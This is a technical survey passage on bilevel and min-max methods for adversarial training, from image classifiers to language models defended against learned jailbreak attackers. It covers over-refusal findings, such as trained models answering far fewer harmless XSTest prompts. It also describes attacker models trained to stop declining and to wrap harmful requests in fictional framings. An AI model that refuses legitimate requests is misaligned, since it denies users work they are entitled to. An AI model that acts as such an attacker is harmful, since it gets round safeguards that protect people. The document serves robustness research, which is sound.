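| Allows for the response | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

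The better solution sacrifices some performance on clean inputs to make the attacker switch to a weaker attack. Alternating updates can't find this solution, because at θ = 1/3 a small reduction in θ doesn't help unless the attacker also changes its attack.

### Danskin's theorem

Suppose that the penalty also counts in the outer objective, so that both levels share one loss:

min over θ of max over φ of ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ − φ)² − φ²

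The solution is now θ = 1/3, the same point where the alternating updates settled. The penalty doesn't contain θ, so the direct term is still 3θ − 1. The response gradient is zero because the attacker has chosen the φ at which this same objective has zero slope in φ. Changing θ still shifts the attacker's φ, but a small shift from that point doesn't change the objective to first order.

Danskin's theorem (1967) generalizes this. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the point that attains it. The theorem needs a closed and bounded set of attacks and a loss whose gradient in θ changes continuously. The simple gradient formula also needs the maximum to be unique. Under these conditions, standard adversarial training can treat δ as a constant and still compute the correct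 gradient, provided it has found the true worst perturbation.

Limits on the perturbation don't change this. If a pixel's worst value lies strictly between −8 and +8, the loss has no slope there. If the worst value is at a limit and the loss is still rising towards it, a small change in θ doesn't move the pixel. In both cases, the product of the slope and the pixel's response is zero. Zhang and colleagues say that the response gradient is generally nonzero under such limits even when the losses are exact opposites. Their own optimality conditions imply otherwise, because the attack loss can have a slope only in the directions of the binding limits, and the attacker's response has no component in those directions.

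A more serious difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any one of them still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

The corollary can fail. Suppose a target model has two parameters, u and v, and two perturbations cause losses of 5 + 2u + v and 5 − u + v. At u = v = 0, both losses are 5. A gradient step of size 0.1 computed from the first perturbation alone moves u to −0.2 and v to −0.1. This lowers the first loss to 4.5 but raises the second to 5.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step would also increase the worst-case loss, whereas lowering v alone would have reduced both losses.

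*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem for convex losses that explains the good direction. When perturbations tie, the valid slopes of the worst-case loss are all the weighted averages of their gradients. In the example, these gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). One third of the first plus two thirds of the second is (0, 1), and moving against it lowers v without changing the other parameter.

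Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method approximates the steepest downhill direction from a finite number of tied perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the method increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, and training was more stable. However, PGD gave better results on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, which are standard components of image classifiers. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. The counterexample is correct, but there is little evidence that ties do much harm in practice.

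### When the attacker's answer is only approximate

PGD doesn't reliably find the exact maximum, so Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Suppose the attacker in the shared-loss example starts at φ = 0 and takes gradient steps of size ½, each covering half the remaining distance to −θ. The exact solution is still θ = 0.333.

| Attack steps | Attacker's answer | θ, ignoring the response | θ, allowing for it |
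| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.5θ | 0.400 | 0.364 |
| 2 | −0.75θ | 0.364 | 0.340 |
| 3 | −0.875θ | 0.348 | 0.335 |

With no attack steps, the direct term is zero at θ = 0.5 and training stops there. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly warns that a poor inner solution can leave the outer update with no useful direction. With at least one step, including the response gradient helps exactly as much as doubling the number of attack steps. The factor of two is specific to this example, but in general a stronger attack is an alternative to the response gradient when the two levels share a loss. This is not true when the losses differ. In the original problem, where the penalty appears only in the attacker's loss, alternating updates settle at 1/3 even against a perfect attacker.

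The full gradient is more accurate, but with an approximate attacker it is the gradient of the loss that this attacker reaches, not of the worst-case loss. The response gradient therefore also pushes θ towards values that weaken the attack without reducing the worst-case loss, for example by flattening the loss around the attack's starting point so that the search makes no progress.

Most PGD attacks have no useful response gradient, because each step uses only the sign of the pixel gradient. A tiny change in θ almost never flips a sign, so the final perturbation usually stays the same. When a sign does flip, the perturbation jumps, and the gradient is undefined at that point. A method has to change the attack to obtain a useful response gradient.

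### Differentiating through the attack

The most direct way to compute the response is unrolling, which treats the attacker's steps as part of the target model's own computation and differentiates through them. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, applied it to language models with a method called SALT. Its attacker doesn't write text. It perturbs the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. One training step works like this:

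1. Add a small random perturbation to the embeddings.
2. Take K gradient steps, without the sign operation, that increase the KL divergence between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed embeddings. Project back onto the allowed set after each step.
3. Alongside each step, compute how the new perturbation depends on θ, both directly and through the perturbation from the step before.
4. Update θ using the clean loss plus λ times this KL divergence, including the response gradient.

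In the original quadratic problem, where the penalty applies only to the attacker, unrolling gives θ = 0.308 with one attack step, 0.246 with two and 0.221 with three, approaching the true solution of 0.2.

SALT's two levels share the same KL divergence, and the clean loss doesn't depend on the perturbation, so the response gradient would vanish if the attacker were exact. It doesn't vanish because the attacker takes only K = 1 or 2 steps. Zuo and colleagues keep K small on purpose because they want better accuracy on ordinary text rather than robustness, and a strong attacker can reduce that accuracy.

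The experiments compared SALT with SMART, a similar method that omits the response gradient. GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, and BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. ANLI contains examples that people made difficult by testing them against a model during collection.

| Test | No attacker | SMART | SALT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE, average score | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
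| English–Vietnamese, BLEU | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German–English, BLEU | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French–English, BLEU | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English–German, BLEU | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| ANLI, accuracy | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.3% |

SALT did better than SMART on every test. Its results held up over a wide range of perturbation limits, while SMART's fell steadily as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.5. SMART also restrains each update to the model, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the response gradient. Only ANLI measures robustness, since the other tests use ordinary text.

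SALT's unrolling takes about two additional backward passes, because it has few steps and the perturbation is small compared with the model. Long unrolling is harder. For a problem outside adversarial training, *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compared unrolled gradients with exact ones and found that the estimates became less accurate as the number of steps grew. Some were several orders of magnitude too large. Dropping some second-derivative terms made the estimates more stable, and limiting the gradient's size gave further protection.

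A learned attacker adds another difficulty. If it takes the target model's gradient as input, as the best attackers by Jiang and colleagues do, θ affects the attack in two ways. It changes the gradient that the attacker receives now, and it changes the parameters φ that the attacker's training will eventually reach. Differentiating through the input gradient takes little compute, but differentiating through φ means differentiating through the training of a whole network. Zuo and colleagues cite earlier work on generative adversarial networks in which unrolling the discriminator did not reliably help, and they attribute this to the discriminator's many parameters, which make the gradients noisy.

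Implicit differentiation avoids the long chain of steps. Let G be the attacker's objective, and use subscripts for derivatives. At the attacker's best answer G_φ = 0, and this stays true as θ changes. Differentiating the condition gives:

dφ∗/dθ = −(G_φφ)⁻¹ G_φθ

In the quadratic example both second derivatives are −1, so the formula gives −1, as before. For an attacker with a million parameters, the matrix G_φφ has a trillion entries. *SGHA* (2026) describes several algorithms that gradually track the solution of the linear system instead of inverting this matrix, but they still need products with second derivatives.

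### Fast-BAT

Zhang and colleagues found an inner problem for which the response has a simple formula. They start from Fast-AT, the single-step method by Wong, Rice and Kolter. Let z be the starting perturbation, s the step size, and g the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the pixels at z. The single-step attack is:

δ = clip(z + s × sign(g))

"Clip" returns each pixel to the allowed range. This δ exactly solves a simplified inner problem in which the attacker maximises a linear function with slopes sign(g), minus a penalty for distance from z. Zhang and colleagues therefore read Fast-AT as a bilevel method with the attacker's response set to zero. If the starting point doesn't depend on θ, zero is the correct value almost everywhere, because a small enough change in θ almost never changes sign(g).

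Their own method, Fast-BAT, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign:

δ∗(θ) = clip(z + s × g)

The perturbation now changes smoothly with θ, except where a pixel reaches a limit. The response is s × ∂g/∂θ for a pixel strictly inside its limits and zero for a clipped pixel. The response gradient is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's response times the slope of the training loss with respect to that pixel. Zhang and colleagues treat the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels as zero, arguing that ReLU networks are close to linear in small regions. Computing these derivatives raised PGD accuracy only from 48.83% to 49.13% and made training about a third slower.

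The results are for a small network, PreActResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. Fast-AT-GA is Fast-AT with an added penalty that keeps the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels similar at nearby inputs. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for each perturbation limit, which is the same in training and testing.

| Training method | Clean, ±8/255 | AutoAttack, ±8/255 | Clean, ±16/255 | AutoAttack, ±16/255 |
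| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| Fast-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% |

Fast-BAT was more robust than the other fast methods at both limits, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the results are averages over ten runs. It also beat Fast-AT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (23.97% against 21.72%) and on Tiny ImageNet (17.64% against 12.31%). Fast-BAT took 61.4 seconds per epoch, compared with 23.1 for Fast-AT and 75.3 for Fast-AT-GA.

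Ordinary seven-step PGD remained the most robust, but Zhang and colleagues report that training with it took 121.5 minutes, against 20.5 for Fast-BAT and 7.7 for Fast-AT. Differences in implementation probably account for part of the sixteenfold gap between PGD and Fast-AT, since seven-step PGD needs only about four times as many gradient computations.

Single-step training is also prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. With Fast-AT, robust accuracy fell sharply once the perturbation limit exceeded 8/255, unless training stopped early. Fast-BAT avoided this collapse, and its pixel gradients stayed similar at nearby points. They were almost as similar as with Fast-AT-GA, even though Fast-BAT has no penalty to enforce this.

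The experiments don't separate the effect of the response gradient from that of the change of attack. Two-step PGD, which has no response gradient, also avoided the collapse. Fast-BAT failed when Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual starting point, an unsigned gradient step, with uniform random noise. At ±16/255, clean accuracy fell to 43.42%, and PGD accuracy fell from 27.69% to 21.25%. Starting from a signed step gave a PGD accuracy of 19.42%. Both altered versions kept the response gradient, so it can't be sufficient.

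Fast-BAT does not follow the full gradient either. The exact formula gives the two terms equal weight, but in the main experiment at ±16/255 the response term's learning rate is only 0.0125 times that of the direct term. Lowering this factor to 0.008 reduced PGD accuracy to 20.53%, and raising the factor to 0.025 reduced accuracy to 21.42%. These drops may not be due to the response term, because the runs seem to have changed the attack's step size too. Zhang and colleagues tied the factor to the step size, and several results appear in their tests of both. They did not test Fast-BAT's attack with the response term set to zero.

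There is at least no sign that Fast-BAT's target model merely learned to make its gradients less useful to the attacker. The improvement holds under AutoAttack, and attacks built on other networks worked less well than attacks built on the model itself, as is normal for a model that doesn't mask its gradients.

### Avoiding second derivatives

Newer bilevel methods get the response gradient from first derivatives alone. One approach lets the optimiser choose φ as well as θ, and charges it for any φ that falls short of the attacker's best answer:

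min over θ and φ of F(θ, φ) + γ × [ max over φ′ of G(θ, φ′) − G(θ, φ) ]

As γ grows, φ must approach the attacker's true answer. In the quadratic example, the term in brackets is ½(θ + φ)², and the solution is θ = 0.216 for γ = 10 and 0.202 for γ = 100, approaching 0.2. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the inner maximum needs only a first derivative, so γ times the difference between two gradients of G replaces the second derivatives.

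The method still has to solve the inner problem, which takes a lot of computation when φ is a language model. *Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adapts this penalty approach to fine-tuning language models, without second derivatives or nested loops. *Bilevel Optimization for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a single loop and proves that it converges. In experiments, its method improved the quality of images from generative adversarial networks. It was also applied to sharpness-aware minimisation, where the adversary perturbs a model's weights instead of its inputs, and gave higher accuracy when some training labels were wrong. Neither application tests robustness to adversarial inputs.

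All these methods require the attacker's objective. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) removes this requirement with LeGo-BiO, which only observes the attacks that the attacker produces. LeGo-BiO estimates the attacker's response by changing one parameter of the target model, obtaining a new attack, and dividing the change in the attack by the change in the parameter. In the quadratic example, the attack is −0.5 at θ = 0.5 and −0.4 at θ = 0.4, so the estimated response is −1, which is correct. LeGo-BiO multiplies this estimate by ∂F/∂φ, which the target model can compute itself.

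Qiu and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to ±10/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |
| Fast-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |

Qiu and colleagues take the results as support for bilevel modelling. But both levels in this test use the same cross-entropy loss, so the response gradient would be zero if the attacker were exact. LeGo-BiO's attacker runs PGD, which may be stronger than Fast-AT's single-step attack. The methods also had different learning-rate schedules, and the test has no baseline that trains against the same PGD attacker but ignores its response.

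The computation is a larger problem. The network has 11,172,170 parameters, and one round of updates requires a separate attack for each. At 1,000 attacks per second, a round would take about three hours, so the experiment presumably used a variant that needs less computation. Qiu and colleagues say that the full method suits problems with a moderate number of outer parameters. For large networks they suggest sampling a few parameters at a time, but their convergence proof doesn't cover sampling. The proof also assumes that the attacker's response changes smoothly with θ, which is false for PGD with sign steps.

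LeGo-BiO suits the experiment on language-model data much better than it suits adversarial training. The outer problem in that experiment has only two parameters, the weights on two groups of training examples, and the inner problem fine-tunes a language model with a billion parameters. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss similar to that of methods with full access to the inner objective. In adversarial training, the outer problem has millions or billions of parameters.

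### Attackers that write text

No published study seems to have estimated a response gradient through an attacker that samples text. The hard part is estimating dφ∗/dθ, which describes how a fully trained attacker would differ if it had been trained against a slightly different target model. Reinforcement learning can estimate the other factor, ∂F/∂φ, from sampled prompts and the target model's rewards, even though text is discrete.

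There is a formula for an idealised attacker. Suppose that it has AdvGame's KL penalty, with weight β, and can give every prompt any probability it likes. Write A(x, θ) for its expected reward from prompt x, and D(x, θ) for the target model's. The attacker's best strategy then has the same form as the target model's in AdvGame:

p∗(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp( A(x, θ) / β )

Differentiating the target model's average reward under this strategy gives:

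response gradient = (1/β) × covariance of D(x, θ) and ∂A(x, θ)/∂θ, over prompts x drawn from p∗

These are rewards, so the target model moves in the direction of the gradient. It gains by raising the attacker's reward on prompts it handles well and lowering that reward on prompts it handles badly. Both quantities can be estimated from samples, without second derivatives.

In the earlier example with two prompts, the target model gets a reward of 5 and the attacker 2 on prompt 1, while they get 1 and 3 on prompt 2. If the reference model writes both prompts equally often and β = 1, the attacker writes prompt 1 about 27% of the time. If the target model raises the attacker's reward on prompt 1 by a small amount h, the attacker writes that prompt more often, which adds about 0.79h to the target model's average reward. If this change also lowers the target model's own reward on prompt 1 by h/2,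 its average reward falls by only about 0.13h as a direct result, so the change is still worthwhile. An update that ignores the attacker's response includes only this direct loss, so it lowers the attacker's reward on prompt 1 instead of raising it.

If its update allows for the attacker's response, a target model could learn to fail against mild attacks to draw the attacker away from severe ones. That would help only against attackers with rewards and behavior similar to those of the training attacker. Ignoring the response may be safer if the aim is to resist unknown attackers.

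The nearest existing work, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), is on alignment. It treats whoever chooses the reward model as the leader and the language model trained on it as the follower. A formula gives the follower's best response, so the leader can anticipate it and choose a reward that differs from what users want if training on that reward serves users better.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two 1.5-billion-parameter language models as leader and follower, with the follower's learning rate set to 2.5 times the leader's. A faster follower stays closer to its best response, but its speed doesn't add the response gradient to the leader's update. Without that gradient, the target model in the quadratic example ends at 1/3 even if the attacker plays its exact best response at every step.

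The order of play can also remove the need for the target model's update to allow for the attacker's response. In the game that Wen and colleagues define, the attacker moves first, and the equilibrium requires the target model to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts that the attacker would rarely write. Because the target model answers after seeing the prompt, it has no later move to anticipate, so only the attacker must allow for a response. A real target model uses one θ for all prompts, so it can only approximate this equilibrium.

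## What the weights on auxiliary losses do

In the quadratic example, the response gradient mattered when only the attacker's objective included the penalty, and it vanished when both objectives did. The effect of an auxiliary loss therefore depends on its weight, on which objective contains it, and on whether it varies with θ, φ or both.

### Which terms change the attack

| Auxiliary term | Objective | Varies with | Effect |
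| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on clean or benign inputs | Outer | θ | Changes the best θ, but not the attacker's best response to a given θ |
| Penalty for outputs that change under attack, if the attacker doesn't also maximise it | Outer | θ and φ | Makes the problem differ from min-max |
| Penalty for unreadable or repetitive attacks | Inner | φ | Changes the attack and makes the problem differ from min-max |
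| Clean loss added to the attacker's objective | Inner | θ | None |

The attacker cannot change the loss on clean inputs, so this loss is a constant in the attacker's problem. In the quadratic example with μ = 2, the attacker's best response is φ = −θ for every λ. Raising λ from 0.25 to 1 to 4 lowers the best θ from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.06, and φ changes only because θ does.

Multiplying the attacker's whole objective by a positive number also leaves its best response unchanged, though it can affect how a learned attacker trains, since larger gradients mean larger steps. Multiplying only the attack loss by ten leads to the same φ as dividing the penalty by ten. If both levels share one objective that contains λ times the attack loss minus μ times the penalty, the attacker's choice depends on the ratio μ/λ, so a developer who raises λ to make the target model more robust also loosens the limits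 on the attacker.

### A penalty that only the attacker pays

Write R(φ) for the penalty, set λ = 1, and suppose that the attacker's best φ is not at the edge of its allowed range. At that point the attack loss and μR have the same slope in φ, because otherwise the attacker could still improve. The slope of the attack loss in the outer objective is therefore μ∇R, and the chain rule gives:

response gradient = μ (dφ∗/dθ)ᵀ ∇R

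If the outer objective also subtracts μR, this term cancels and the problem becomes min-max. The table shows the difference in the quadratic example, where R is ½φ². The outer loss is the clean loss plus the attack loss, without the penalty.

| μ | Best θ, bilevel | Best θ, min-max | Outer loss at the bilevel θ | Outer loss at the min-max θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.444 |
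| 3 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.346 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.474 | 0.276 | 0.277 |

Training also settles at the min-max solutions if the target model's updates ignore the attacker's response. This mistake matters less under a heavier penalty. The attacker's response is φ = −θ/(μ − 1), so at μ = 10 it moves only a ninth as far as θ does, and ignoring that movement raises the target model's loss by less than 0.001. But an attacker penalized this heavily hardly attacks at all, and whether or not the updates account for its response, θ settles close to 0.5, the best value when φ stays at zero.

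A light penalty has the opposite problem. At μ = 1.1, ignoring the attacker's response raises the loss by 0.34. Below μ = 1, the attacker has no best response, because the attack loss grows faster than the penalty and φ can increase without limit.

### TRADES and the cost of robustness

The standard min-max problem has no clean loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one in TRADES, the training loss behind many of the image results above. (They are a different group from the one behind Fast-BAT.) They start by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One is its error on clean images. The other is the share of images that it labels correctly until an attacker changes them. Neither part is smooth, so TRADES replaces each with a loss:

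min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + λ × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a clean image and x′ is any allowed perturbed version of it. The paper writes 1/λ where this formula has λ. The attack term compares the perturbed output with the clean output, not with the correct label. PGD searches for x′, starting from the clean image plus a little random noise because the gradient is zero at the clean image. λ multiplies the attacker's whole objective, so the attack steps don't contain it and TRADES is still a min-max problem.

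In adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, the attacker and the target model have different objectives. The attacker maximises only the loss on the correct label, while the target model minimises both that loss and the distance between its clean and perturbed outputs.

A classifier that gives every image the same output has a TRADES attack loss of zero, so only the clean loss penalizes it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with points spread evenly along a line. The correct label switches every ε, and the attacker may move a point by ε. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly is always wrong under attack. One that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A small λ favours the first classifier and a large λ favours the second. Photographs are easier, because a change of ±8/255 seldom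 alters what a picture shows. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't measure how much they do in practice.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of λ and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Six of the ten values are shown below.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
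| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As λ increases from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy rises by about 4.2 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 1 to 5, it rises by only 1.1 points for each point lost. On handwritten digits, there is almost no trade-off. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

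Zhang and colleagues used weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments, although their reported sweep stops at 5. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, increasing the weight from 1 to 6 raised robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%. Robust accuracy therefore rose about two points for each point of clean accuracy lost, a better ratio than on ResNet-18 over nearly the same range, so a weight tuned on one network may not suit another.

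### Utility losses for language models

For a language model, the clean loss is usually called a utility loss and measures how well the model handles ordinary requests. A model that refuses everything is the counterpart of the classifier with a constant output.

Sweeps of this weight are rare. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports one for a method that attacks the model's internal activations rather than its prompts. Earlier work found that a single direction in these activations can control whether a model refuses. In each of ten training rounds, a fixed attacker finds such a direction and deletes it together with all those from previous rounds, and the model is trained to refuse harmful prompts without them. The utility loss is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and the trained model on 4,700 benign prompts, 200 of which resemble harmful ones.

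The researchers varied the weight on the utility loss from 0 to 2 on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. (A higher weight corresponds to a lower λ.) As the weight increased, the share of benign requests the model answered rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of the change came below a weight of 1, the value they used in their other experiments. This trade-off is far better than the one in TRADES, perhaps because harmful and benign requests are easier to tell apart than an image and its perturbed copy.

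Accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed little during this sweep, from 60.0% to 60.5%. A developer who checked only these tests would have missed that the model trained without a utility loss was refusing most users' requests. The same paper gives a starker example for continuous adversarial training, which perturbs word embeddings. With this method, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, but the share of prompts it answered on XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded like harmful ones, fell from 98% to 18%.

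Other studies chose the weight without a reported test:

- *MixAT* (2025) trains on paraphrased harmful requests with an added perturbation to their embeddings. Its objective lowers the probability of harmful answers, raises that of safe answers and includes a utility loss, and the formula simply adds the three. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%, while XSTest answers fell from 98% to 40%. The paper does vary how often the attack starts from a paraphrase, which had little effect on usefulness.
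- Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, give the attack loss a weight of 0.2 and the utility loss 0.8, so λ is 0.25. They trained five models with attacks of six different lengths, always with these weights.
- Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, write a weight in front of each loss. Their list of training settings, which they describe as complete, gives neither value.

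Yi and colleagues' results also show that a utility loss may not be enough to keep a model from refusing harmless requests. Their training data included 5,000 harmless requests and 128 that only look harmful. Even so, training raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful from 10.0% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 22.5% to 83.1% for Mistral-7B.

Yi and colleagues therefore added a correction applied after training. A small classifier detects the internal representations of harmless requests that look harmful, and the method shifts these representations towards those of plainly harmless requests. Refusals fell to 36.2% for Llama and 45.0% for Mistral, although another of their tables gives 26.2% for Llama. On Mistral, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 10.7% to 26.4%, as one would expect. On Llama it fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain, since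 the correction should make a model refuse less often.

### Several rewards at once

Bullwinkel and colleagues set the balance mainly through the mix of prompts. In their method, AdvGRPO, half of each of the target model's batches comes from the attacker and the other half consists of benign requests. The target is Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. The two models then take turns learning for ten steps while the other stays frozen, for up to 500 steps.

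GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It gives several scores from 0 to 10, which the method combines into rewards between 0 and 1:

attack reward = relevance × (harm + detail) / 200

helpfulness reward = relevance × detail / 100

prompt reward = faithfulness × (use of the assigned strategy + fluency) / 200

The attacker receives the attack reward and the prompt reward. The target model receives 1 minus the attack reward on harmful objectives, and the helpfulness reward on benign ones. Because the attacker's reward is multiplied by the answer's relevance, an irrelevant answer earns the attacker nothing, however harmful or detailed it is.

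As a side effect, the attack reward gives the target model less for a relevant, detailed but harmless answer to a harmful objective than for a flat refusal. If such an answer scores 10 for relevance, 10 for detail and 0 for harmfulness, the attacker gets 0.5, so the target model also gets only 0.5, whereas a flat refusal would get it nearly 1. The harmful half of the batch therefore favours short refusals, and the benign half has to counter this.

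Bullwinkel and colleagues include the benign prompts to stop the target model from refusing everything, but they tested only a share of one half. The sweep in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* suggests that a model trained without benign prompts would refuse a great deal, though perhaps not everything.

The attacker's attack reward has a weight of 1, and its prompt reward has a weight of 0.5. Attackers that reason before they write receive a third reward, also weighted 0.5, for reasoning that is concise, faithful to the objective and committed to the task. Without this training, such models often recognise that they are writing an attack and decline. After training, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 0% to 79.1% on one set of harmful objectives.

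Weights on raw rewards can be misleading, because a reward that varies little between attempts has little influence. Suppose the attack reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 across a group of attempts and the prompt reward has one of 0.05. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the attack reward counts 16 times as much as the prompt reward, rather than twice as much. AdvGRPO avoids this with GDPO, which rescales each reward to a standard deviation of 1 within the group before applying the weights. This restores the intended ratio of two to one.

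The researchers tested this and two other parts of the method by removing each in turn. The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs. The first three columns are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
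| Weighted sum of raw rewards | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Turns of one step, not ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that rescaling the rewards and training the attacker beforehand are especially important for safety. The means are consistent with this, but three runs that vary by 15 points can't establish a difference of 9 or 10. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that rescaling makes the outcome less variable on HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

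The main results come from one run for each attacker.

| Test | Original model | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench attacks succeeding | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN attacks succeeding | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest attacks succeeding | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
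| XSTest prompts answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 73.5% | 73.4% | 73.3% |

With the same weights and the same share of benign prompts, the larger attacker produced a safer model that also refused more. This may be because AdvGRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If a weak attacker fails every time, only the benign half of the batch affects the update. A stronger attacker succeeds on some attempts, so the harmful half has more influence even though the weights are unchanged.

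The study also reports that AdvGRPO's models answer 95.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame's. But it takes the AdvGame figure from Paulus and colleagues, who measured 82.4% for the original Qwen model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 95.6% for that model. AdvGame scored only 1.2 points below the original model in Paulus and colleagues' test, so most of the gap seems to come from differences between the two groups' tests.

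### Keeping attacks readable and varied

The prompt reward and a KL penalty are two ways to keep an attacker's text readable. The KL penalty can fail if its weight, β, is too high or too low. In the earlier formula for an ideal attacker, a prompt's probability is proportional to p_ref × exp(reward/β).

In an example with three prompts, the reference model is equally likely to write two fluent ones, a weak one with a reward of 0.1 and a strong one with a reward of 0.6. It is 100,000 times less likely to write the third, a string of gibberish with a reward of 0.9.

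| β | Strong prompt, compared with the weak one | Gibberish, compared with the strong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.05 times as likely | About 100,000 times less likely |
| 0.1 | 148 times as likely | About 5,000 times less likely |
| 0.02 | 72 billion times as likely | 33 times as likely |

At β = 10 the attacker learns almost nothing, and at β = 0.02 it mostly writes gibberish. The useful range depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value from one study may not work in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues use 0.1 for the attacker, as AdvGame does, and 0.05 for the target model, but they do not report testing other values.

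Fixed attackers have similar settings. In Fast-BAT, the weight on the penalty for leaving the starting point sets the size of the attack step. Yi and colleagues multiply the change they make to a model's activations by 0.6. They found that a much larger factor distorts the model's output and a much smaller one makes the attack too weak to train against.

Some violations are too serious to handle with a weighted term, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the reward to zero. They do this to the prompt reward when the formatting of the attacker's text suggests that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself. They also do it to the target model's reward when the model replies to an English request mostly or partly in a non-Latin script, which could confuse the judge.

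Readable attacks can still be repetitive. AdvGRPO's attacker ended up presenting almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this with a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. The bonus applies to the first five tokens of the prompt, where the attacker usually settles on its strategy. Its weight is 0.01 when the average reward is at least 0.8 and rises towards a maximum as the average falls below that, so that an attacker with low rewards explores more.

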